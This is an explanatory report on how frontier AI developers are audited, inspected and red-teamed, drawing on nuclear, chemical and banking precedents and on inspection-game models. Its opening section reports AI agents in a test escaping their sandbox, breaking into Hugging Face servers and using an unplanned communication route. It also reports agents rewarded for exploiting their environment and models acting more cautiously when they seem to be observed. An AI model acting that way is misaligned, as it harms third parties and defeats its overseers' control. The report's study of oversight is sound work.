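# How auditors and regulators check frontier AI developers: inspections and adversarial testing held in reserve

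## Who checks frontier AI developers, and what they can look at

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Government agencies, nonprofit research groups and private firms check these companies from outside by testing the models, reading internal records, interviewing staff, and comparing what they find with the law or the company's own promises. This practice is new and still limited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside testers have only the access of an ordinary user. Some outside bodies have stronger powers, such as the right to demand records, but they rarely use them, so most of the time these powers influence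 a developer only if it expects someone to use them.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how little outsiders may know about what goes on inside a developer. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two of its models, set up as agents, which carried out long tasks on their own with software tools. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

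Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its staff had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and determined that an AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but they did not know which model was behind it. They reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems, but nobody yet connected it with the attack. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

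So for a week after the attack ended, the victim had traces of it but didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't know that the culprit was in its own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that earlier, in May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages by an unplanned route and reaching the internet without permission, and that on 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI didn't make these signs public until August.

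A developer, like an outsider, can be unaware of information held within the company. OpenAI as a company didn't know everything that was in its logs or that some of its employees had seen. Managers in that position can answer every question from an outsider in good faith and still give misleading answers.

What outsiders learned afterwards depended on how they got access. OpenAI invited two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the signs of May and June. The Alabama attorney general's office sent a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, which suggests that only OpenAI held them.

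Auditors have to get information from the company they are auditing and then use it to verify that company's claims, which *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes as a perennial problem of auditing. The central question is how a check can constrain a company that knows more than the auditor and controls the auditor's access.

### What there is to look at, from training to update

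The answer depends partly on when the checker arrives, because a model leaves different evidence behind at each stage of its life.

Developing a model starts with a training run, in which computers adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. An outsider could examine the compute accounts to see how much hardware the company assigned to each run and whether its declared totals match its logs. The outsider could also look at the training data, and at the tasks and rewards the developer used. The rewards mattered in the OpenAI case. Axios reported that the company's investigators found that during one run the agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some of them earned a positive reward for it. Someone testing the finished model might well notice that habit, but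 would need the developer's training records to find out where it came from. Brundage and colleagues wrote that at the start of 2026 outside evaluators rarely if ever got training data or even basic documentation of how a model was trained.

During the run the developer saves versions of the model, known as checkpoints. An examiner with a series of checkpoints can work out roughly when a behaviour first appeared, but it is hard to know that the series is complete. After the incident, staff at OpenAI reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family and locked away the weights. On 29 July the company shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family, which it had identified only after the first sweep. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has left nothing important off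 the list. OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint even in an emergency, with its whole staff to call on, so an outsider who starts from the company's list is unlikely to notice a gap in it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, often before any release and sometimes with no release planned. The Hugging Face attack began during internal deployment, and public testing covers little of it. Customers could not have tested the prototype, and the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they could test, runs with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off or reduced for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the set-up ChatGPT uses. Good behaviour in the public product is therefore weak evidence of how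 the same model behaves in the laboratory.

The evidence on internal deployment consists of system logs, monitoring dashboards, incident reports, message threads, and what employees remember. To learn why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June, an outsider would have to read their messages or ask them. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He thinks even a million documents are useless to an auditor if nobody is there to explain them.

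Outsiders can first gather evidence without asking the developer once a model is released. Anyone with an account can try the model, and the developer usually publishes a system card, a description of the model's properties and risks, whose claims others can then test. A few outside groups get access before launch, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Most of them get black-box access, which means they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Some material stays with the company even after release, including user complaints and records of misuse.

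Developers also change models after release. They train them further, alter the software around them, or find cheaper ways to run them, and Brundage and colleagues found that they frequently do so without letting outside testers examine the changes first. Some providers switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. An evaluator can therefore publish a careful assessment of a model that is no longer running. One tool, stampr-AI, monitors public interfaces for changes in a model's "fingerprint". Outsiders might use it to detect that an old result is out of date, but they would still need to ask the developer what changed.

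### Audit, inspection, evaluation and red teaming

Writers on the subject use these words loosely. Stein and colleagues, for instance, use "audit" to mean evaluations, inspections and monitoring. These activities are worth distinguishing because they require different rights and support different conclusions.

An audit is an outside assessment of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. In an early example, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic made its own case about sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four levels they propose. At each higher level the auditor takes less on trust, and at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for now. The weak point of any audit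 is its standard, since a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" will pass a check of that claim. Krywko reported in September 2026 that the field still had no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

An inspection is an examination of a developer's premises, systems, records or staff under a legal or contractual right. It differs from other checks because the developer can't refuse it without breaking the law or a contract. The Alabama attorney general's office took a step towards an inspection with its subpoena.

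An evaluation measures some property of a model or system. For example, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to learn whether it could speed up AI research and development. As Tom's Guide noted, METR stated that its summary did not assess whether the model keeps to its intended goals and limits, so the result is not a general certificate of safety. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July was also an evaluation, which OpenAI ran on its own models.

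Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail to learn how they fail. Specialist groups such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs do this by looking for inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Evaluators usually work through a prepared set of tasks, whereas red teams look for failures that nobody thought to list. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers lacked skill or time.

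### Who does the checking

Regulators have legal powers to check developers. The main regulator in the European Union is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. In the United States, much of the activity is at state level, where attorneys general can investigate and California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers. The Federal Trade Commission, a national consumer-protection and competition agency, has also opened an investigation into the industry.

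Government testing institutes have technical staff and generally work by agreement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, sometimes with deeper access than other outsiders get. They have found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch. These fixes are some of the better evidence that outside checks have an effect.

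Among the nonprofits, METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo Research concentrates on deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported in August 2026 that models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effect was small on average, but the answers became more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, so testers may see more cautious behaviour than other users do.

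Commercial firms sell similar services. Irregular has evaluated the cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's models. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside the developer.

These groups overlap. METR provides technical help to the EU's AI Office under contract and receives some of its funding from the UK institute. A regulator may have the right to inspect a developer but rely on a nonprofit for the expertise to interpret what it finds.

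Researchers disagree about how to divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, the claims were costly to verify, and the risks were uncertain or fell on third parties. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work while governments set the rules and punish negligent audits. They argue that governments struggle to hire experts and keep pace with the technology,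 and that concentrating oversight in one institution is unwise.

Stein and colleagues' comparison of industries can't settle this because it looks at who does the auditing and doesn't measure how well it works. Neither arrangement settles what access auditors get. The British and American institutes test unreleased models because the developers let them. A public body with no right of entry needs the developer's permission, much as a private firm does.

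## What it means to hold an inspection in reserve

A right of entry would free a public body from depending on the developer's permission, but that right alone does not give the body reserve capacity. Reserve capacity is inspection or testing ability that a body keeps ready and uses only at random or for a specific reason. To have it, the body needs a right to inspect under a law or contract, people and tools able to do the work, and access when it demands it. The developer must also face some consequence if inspectors find a violation.

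Suppose a regulator hears that a developer has been running an unreleased model inside the company with its safeguards off, contrary to the developer's own published rules. If the regulator has no right to the system logs, the developer can lawfully refuse to provide them. If it has the right but no engineers, nobody on its staff can interpret the logs. Even with good engineers it can fail, because the developer may spend four months negotiating over confidentiality while the older logs expire. And if the regulator proves the violation but can't fine the company, order a change or publish the finding, the developer loses very little. The regulator needs legal access, technical staff, timely access and the power to act on what it finds, and strength in one doesn't make up for the lack of another.

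Evidence for this comes mostly from other industries. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared seven American regimes that make companies protect dangerous or sensitive things, such as reactors, chemicals and health records. They concluded that a regime needs a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement, and that regimes with a weak element got less compliance. Clear requirements give inspectors a stated rule to inspect against, which the four conditions take for granted. The researchers had little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so their conclusion rests on judgement more than measurement. The evidence is clear in one case, where a federal agency enforced security standards at American sites with high-risk chemicals until its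 legal authority expired in 2023. It has been unable to enforce them since.

### Scheduled audits, random and for-cause inspections, and standing presence

The timing of a check determines how much a company can prepare for it. A company knows roughly when a scheduled audit will come. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fully reviews each one on site about every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations*. A schedule ensures that no bank goes unexamined for long, but it also gives banks time to tidy up.

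A random inspection gives the developer no warning. The inspecting body chooses the date, the site or the set of records at random, so it can inspect a developer without suspecting or accusing it of anything.

A for-cause inspection needs a trigger, such as an incident, a complaint or a suspicious gap in the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, can make inspections of this kind. Its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces terms from its agreement with North Korea. Besides routine inspections, the agency could make a "special inspection" if it considered the country's information inadequate for it to do its job.

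A body can hold random and for-cause inspections in reserve, but a standing presence is in use all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and each plant has at least two. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and sometimes inspect at night or at weekends. Before the programme began, the NRC's regional inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at plants and relied heavily on what the owners told them.

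Resident inspectors also make for-cause inspections more likely because they are on site to notice problems that would justify one. Plant employees can take safety complaints to them, and they make the commission's first assessment of any incident. An inspector stationed at OpenAI might have heard of the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share its views. The OCC's *Bank Supervision and Examination* describes a continuous on-site presence at the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that these resident examiners had grown too close to managers and ignored signs of unsafe behaviour. American Banker reported that the OCC responded by cutting the number of residents and moving the rest to a different bank every five years. The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years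 at one plant and discourages them from socialising with plant employees.

### Responsive regulation and the case for supervision

Once inspectors find something, the regulator has to decide how hard to respond. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite pictured sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base, then warning letters, civil and criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence, and permanent loss of the licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and comes down again when it does.

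Most cases should end near the base of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the severe sanctions at the top make the milder steps at the base effective, because a company takes a polite request more seriously when it knows what the regulator could do next. The middle steps matter too. If a regulator can only write a letter or shut the company down, the company can safely assume the regulator won't shut it down over a missing log file, so it can ignore the letter.

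Inspection can escalate in the same way, from a question to a demand for records, then to interviews and a search of the company's systems. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes a regime with this flexibility. Wills uses "supervision" to mean that public servants have wide powers to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. They could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. They might begin with informal advice, then require changes or delay a launch, and in extreme cases revoke a licence.

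To give supervisors access, the legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. A developer that shut the supervisors out would lose its permission to train such models.

Wills mainly argues that governments don't yet know which detailed rules would be right. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, and a rule about today's models could be out of date within a year. Supervisors can learn how developers work, including what models they use internally, and hold back until they see a reason to act. Developers also have a reason to be candid, since it can lead to lighter treatment. Such close supervision is expensive, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

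Mitch and colleagues sketch a stricter version, with fixed security standards, in-person inspections, break-in tests by government staff, and penalties up to suspension of operations. They judged it the most secure of their four options and the most burdensome for industry.

The difficulty with holding an inspection in reserve is that supervisors have discretion over when to use it. Wills acknowledges that they may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or defer to an industry that can offer them much higher salaries. Deference is the most serious of these dangers for a reserve, because a supervisor can choose never to escalate, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor has looked and is satisfied or has stopped looking. Wills points to aviation, nuclear power and medicines as industries where supervision is well established. These examples show that governments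 can run it, but supervision of banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Powers that lack a part

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a hard case because its "challenge inspection" has never been used. Any member state can request one if it suspects another member of a violation, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry it out. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

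The OPCW has the people and tools for the inspection it holds in reserve. It runs a situation centre around the clock and practises setting up a mobile laboratory. In May 2025, 13 of its inspectors went to Slovakia to rehearse reconnaissance and sampling among real chemical agents. Its staff also have recent experience from investigating chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere under other procedures.

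Access is much less certain. The treaty obliges member states to arrange entry points, visas and radio frequencies for inspectors in advance. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named an airport or other point of entry, 20 had not given usable information about visas, and 107 had no radio frequencies on file. An inspection team might therefore lose days at the border.

It is hard to tell whether the challenge inspection deters anyone, because a power that works perfectly could go unused for as long as one that everyone has given up on. States may have had nothing to challenge, or they may have avoided making a formal accusation. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for an inspection.

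The UK AI Security Institute has expertise, but it can't make a company hand over a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can only advise the company and warn the government. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie compares it to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers. Developers can also withdraw the access they now give the institute, and oliritchie argues that they may want to as models grow more dangerous, partly because a warning from the institute could later support a negligence claim against them.

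One counter-argument is that companies would tell the institute less if they feared that a regulator would hear of it. oliritchie proposes creating a separate regulator, with strict limits on what the institute passes on. That would protect candour but somewhat weaken the power to inspect held in reserve. The institute's findings are among the most likely reasons for an inspection, and stricter limits would mean that fewer of them reached the regulator, which would have the power to inspect.

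Conversely, a regulator might have the statutory power to demand any record and question any employee, but only five technical staff. Five people could perhaps manage one investigation the size of the Hugging Face case at a time, and every other developer would know they were busy. By comparison, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups. A team of five could hire specialists, as the EU's AI Office does with METR, but it would have to agree the contracts before an incident, or it might spend the first weeks of an emergency on procurement.

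### North Korea's refusal in 1993

In 1993 the IAEA had a clear right to inspect and a capable staff, but North Korea refused to let its inspectors in. North Korea's safeguards agreement had taken effect in April 1992. The next month the country declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and of the waste left over from making it. The two should have matched if they came from the same operation, but they didn't. When the IAEA (1993) briefed the UN Security Council, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, likened them to two odd gloves whose partners were missing. The analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had some that it hadn't declared, but they couldn't show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

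Waste could help settle the matter because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre where North Korea might be storing it. One was a building that IAEA officials had already visited. Their hosts had told them it had a single storey, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping now concealed. At the other, somebody had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

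The IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of both places on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. The agency answered that a military label didn't exempt a site, and it offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets. On 25 February its governing board declared that access was essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept safeguards. On 1 April the board found that the country had breached its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that all the nuclear material had stayed out of weapons. The board reported both findings to the Security Council.

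North Korea's refusal changed what the IAEA had to prove. Until February the two sides were arguing over the chemistry of the samples, and North Korea could always offer another explanation. After the refusal there was a documented breach of the duty to give access, and the board could act on it without knowing what lay under the building. The agency learned nothing from the refusal about the amount of plutonium, and Blix stressed that it had prevented inspectors from taking the samples that might have answered that question.

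The refusal also made concealment a more likely explanation, but only because the agency already had independent evidence about those two places and had offered to protect secrets, which weakened the most innocent reason for keeping inspectors out. Otherwise the refusal would have meant less, since a party with nothing illegal to hide may still have secrets. The same would be true of an AI developer that turned inspectors away to protect its trade secrets. A regulator could learn more from the refusal if it already had its own evidence and had offered to examine the material in confidence. It would also need a rule that made refusal itself a violation.

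The fourth condition, a consequence, was much weaker. In January 1994 a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing to open the two sites (Hansard, 1994). The country tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

### Whether unused powers decay

An inspection power held in reserve may stop being a real power if nobody uses it, and the IAEA's experience supports this concern. In the early 1990s the agency's board decided that special inspections should take place only on "rare occasions". Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, argued in Policy Watch's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) that some people had come to see the power as a theoretical option that never needed to be used. By then the agency had attempted two special inspections. Romania's government had requested one itself, according to the Bulletin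 of the Atomic Scientists, and the other, in North Korea, had failed. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *IAEA Must Reassert its Authority to Save the Nonproliferation Regime* (2009) had made a similar complaint.

Heinonen wanted the IAEA to use its special inspection power in Syria, where it had found uranium particles at the site of a suspected secret reactor. He thought the board's decision should mean that the agency inspects when it needs to, which will be rare if most countries comply. He also noted that South Korea and Libya had opened their sites without a special inspection, so a lack of special inspections does not always mean the power has weakened.

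Skills can also fade. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years' service and has reported that this makes it hard to maintain the right mix of expertise. In November 2024 its member states let it rehire former inspectors, and it says this has led to a noticeable improvement.

Budget cuts can also weaken an inspection regime, less visibly. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes that cut routine inspection hours at American nuclear plants by 38 per cent, partly because some inspections took a lot of effort and found very little. The plants may have become safer, but if they behave well because they expect inspectors, a low number of findings is a poor reason to send fewer.

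The NRC is also giving up its lead in "force-on-force" exercises, mock attacks that test a plant's guards and closely resemble red teaming. NRC staff wrote that their inspectors were still finding deficiencies in these exercises after many earlier rounds. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commission will phase out the drills it leads by 2028, after which the plants will run them while it observes. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the revised security inspections will take about half the previous resources, and the commission will still approve the scenarios. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Bangor Daily News (2026) that the new exercises would be a "dog-and-pony show". The commission replied that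 the change reflects already strong security.

The best reply to the objection is to use the power often, but on a small scale. Training exercises keep inspectors skilled, but they can't show whether a real company will admit them, as the OPCW's missing visas and entry points suggest. An AI regulator could instead demand one batch of logs from each developer on random dates a few times a year, and interview two of the employees who worked with them. The regulator would find out whether its own staff could read the logs and how long the developer took to produce them, and the developer would learn that the regulator does make such demands. The regulator would have to choose the batch and the employees itself, because a developer that chose them could prepare both in advance.

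## When the threat of inspection deters a developer

How often a regulator should demand logs on random dates depends on what the developer stands to gain by breaking a rule and what it expects to lose. The gain, b, might be the extra revenue from launching a model three months early, without the safety tests the developer had promised. The regulator inspects with probability p, and an inspection finds the violation with probability q, the detection probability. If inspectors find it, the developer loses F, which covers the fine, the customers who leave and any delay the regulator orders.

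The developer keeps b whatever happens, and loses F with probability p × q. On average a violation is therefore worth b − pqF, and compliance pays when

pqF ≥ b.

Suppose b is $300 million and F is $1 billion. Then pq has to be at least 0.3. If inspectors find 60 per cent of violations (q = 0.6), a 50 per cent chance of inspection is enough. If they find only 25 per cent, no inspection rate is enough, because p would have to be 1.2. Even a developer that was certain of an inspection would expect to lose only $250 million, leaving it with an expected net gain of $50 million from breaking the rule.

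Inspecting twice for the same violation could help, but only if the second team's chance of finding it is independent of the first's. Two independent inspections with q = 0.25 would find the violation 44 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter. But if the first team missed it because the developer had left a model off its list, a second team working from the same list would probably miss it too.

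A developer that controls what inspectors see can therefore defeat any inspection schedule by pushing q below b/F, which is 0.3 in this example. With p at 0.5, cutting q from 0.6 to 0.25 reduces the expected penalty by $175 million, so the developer would gain from any concealment that cost less than that. Doubling F would double the value of hiding. q can also fall without dishonesty, as when OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint in its own emergency sweep. Regulators can raise q by checking the developer's evidence against other sources, which in this example would deter more than extra visits would.

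The condition simplifies by treating a company as a single decision-maker that calculates carefully. The developer acts on its own estimates of p and q, which may be wrong. Its managers also have personal interests. A manager who fears prosecution may comply even when the company would expect to gain from a violation, and one who expects to leave before the inspectors arrive may commit a violation even when the company would expect to lose by it.

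### Why inspectors stop looking

Inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose that an inspection costs the regulator c and finds an existing violation with probability q, and that a violation causes a loss L unless an inspection finds it. If the developer violates with probability v, an inspection prevents an average loss of vqL, so it is worth making only when vqL is at least c.

Neither side can then settle on a fixed course. If the developer always complies, inspections waste money and the regulator stops making them. The developer then has a reason to violate, which gives the regulator a reason to start inspecting again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Its solution is a mixed equilibrium, a pair of probabilities at which neither side can do better by changing its own. Each side's probability leaves the other indifferent between its two options, so the regulator inspects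 with probability p = b/(qF) and the developer violates with probability v = c/(qL).

Suppose an inspection costs $3 million, a missed violation costs $100 million and q, the chance that an inspection catches a violation, is 0.6. The regulator then inspects 50 per cent of the time, and the violation rate is 5 per cent. If q drops to 0.4, the regulator has to inspect 75 per cent of the time, and the violation rate still rises to 7.5 per cent.

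The violation rate v does not depend on the penalty F. If the legislature doubles F to $2 billion, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating at half as many inspections, so p falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and v stays at 5 per cent. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime and policing in a series of papers that began in 1989. Spengler explains that it contradicts the economist Gary Becker's finding that the best deterrent combines the highest possible penalty with very little effort at detection. Becker's result holds if the chance of detection is fixed, but Tsebelis let that chance depend on the inspector's interests.

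Tsebelis's result that higher penalties reduce inspections but not violations holds only when the penalty is already large enough for inspection to deter the developer. When q is 0.25 and F is $1 billion, deterrence would require an inspection rate of 1.2, which is impossible, so the developer violates every time. Doubling F lowers the required rate to 0.6 and the violation rate to 12 per cent. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game using findings mostly from British studies, also concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

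In 1966, long before Tsebelis wrote, the mathematician Michael Maschler proposed a solution in which the inspector announces an inspection rate in advance and is bound by it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows why this helps. If the regulator commits to a rate slightly above 0.5, the developer does best by complying every time. The regulator then spends about $1.5 million per period on inspections, and there are no violations. Without the commitment, inspections and missed violations cost it $5 million on average. Higher penalties also become useful again, because doubling F lets the regulator commit to half as many inspections and still get full compliance.

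Keeping the promise to inspect is hard because a regulator that finds few problems is tempted to inspect less, as the NRC's cuts showed. Maschler's inspector avoids this temptation by letting a roulette wheel decide whether to inspect, with odds the other side can verify. A legislature could do something similar by setting a minimum inspection rate in law and requiring the regulator to choose the dates by lot.

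### One inspection, several chances to cheat

A team with enough staff for one investigation a year can't carry out another that year once it has used that one. The mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled the problem of holding inspections in reserve as a game. An inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods. The other side, here a developer, can count the inspections as they happen and will break the rules at most once. An inspection always finds a violation that takes place in the same period. The developer gains 1 if it gets away with a violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it.

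Suppose an inspector can make one inspection over two periods and makes it in the first with probability x. The developer can violate in the first period or wait.

- If it violates at once, it loses 1 with probability x and gains 1 with probability 1 − x, so it gains 1 − 2x on average.
- If it waits, there is a probability x that the inspector has used the inspection, and the developer can then violate safely and gain 1. Otherwise the inspector still has the inspection and will certainly use it in the last period, so the developer complies and gains nothing. Waiting is worth x on average.

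The inspector wants the developer's better option to be worth as little as possible, which happens when both options are worth the same. Setting 1 − 2x = x gives x = 1/3, so the inspector uses the inspection at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise holds it in reserve.

With three periods, violating at once is still worth 1 − 2x. Waiting is worth 1 if the inspector uses its inspection in the first period. Otherwise, the developer faces the two-period game, which is worth 1/3 to it. Setting 1 − 2x = x + (1 − x)/3 gives x = 1/4. If the inspector still has its inspection in the second period, it inspects then with probability 1/3. Over the whole game, the probability of inspection is 1/4 in the first period, 1/4 in the second, and 1/2 in the third.

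von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. Write S(n, m) for the number of ways to choose at most m things out of n. When the penalty equals the gain, the chance of inspecting in the first period is S(n − 1, m − 1) divided by S(n, m). The developer's expected gain is the number of ways to choose exactly m things out of n − 1, again divided by S(n, m).

| Periods | Inspections | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Developer's expected gain, as a share of an unpunished violation |
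|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 12 | 1 | 8% | 85% |
| 12 | 3 | 22% | 55% |
| 12 | 6 | 41% | 18% |

If each period is a month, a regulator with one inspection a year leaves the developer with 85 per cent of what it could gain with no regulator. Heavier penalties reduce the developer's expected gain. With one inspection for two periods and a penalty ten times the gain, the regulator needs to inspect in the first period only one time in 12, and the developer's expected gain falls to a twelfth of what it could gain with no regulator.

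An inspection is worth holding back because, until it is used, it restrains the developer in every remaining period. But the developer may violate if it can see that the inspector has none left, for example because all the inspector's staff are busy elsewhere. Commitment doesn't fully solve this problem. In von Stengel's version of Maschler's game, the developer complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection, with a public random draw, instead of a fixed number, so that the developer would never know it was safe to violate.

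Dresher allowed only one violation, and von Stengel extended the game to several, with a different reward for each. If the penalty is proportional to the reward, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. This makes the schedule usable in practice, because inspectors don't know how many violations they have missed.

The assumption that an inspection always catches a violation is harder to defend. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls it "perfect capture" and cites games that drop it. If q, the probability that an inspection catches a violation, is 0.6 in the two-period game, the inspector has to inspect in the first period with probability 0.45 instead of 0.33, and the developer's expected gain also rises to 0.45. If q is 0.25, the developer will violate even when it knows inspectors are coming, so holding an inspection in reserve does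 not deter it.

### Evidence from roads, factories and workplaces

Economists have tested how people and companies respond to more inspection, though not in AI. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800 each. A village normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After the villages won their grants but before they started building, the researchers told 283 of them, in randomly chosen districts, that auditors would certainly come, while the other 325 kept the usual chance.

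To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel had gone into it. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken then compared the likely cost with what the village said it had spent. In villages with the usual odds of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the money for the main items was missing, against 19.2 per cent in villages that expected auditors. The estimated fall depends somewhat on the statistical method, and with one method it was under five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

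The threat of an audit seems to have reduced missing spending even before auditors arrived. During construction, auditors visited one village in each treated subdistrict, mainly to show that the threat was real. They visited the rest only after Olken's engineers had taken their measurements. Missing spending fell by about as much in villages that auditors had not yet visited as in those they had. Under Maschler's theory, the inspector should announce an inspection rate in advance and then visibly keep to it, which is close to what happened here.

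Almost a fifth of the money still went missing after p rose from 0.04 to 1. Olken's explanation is that q and F were low. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were faults of procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase made without proper tenders, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent. The audits also led officials to give more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

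An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a weaker result. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes work with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, each of these plants was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another inspection in each later quarter. 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations, reported that inspections rose from roughly two a year to four. Duflo and colleagues found that the plants complied only slightly more.

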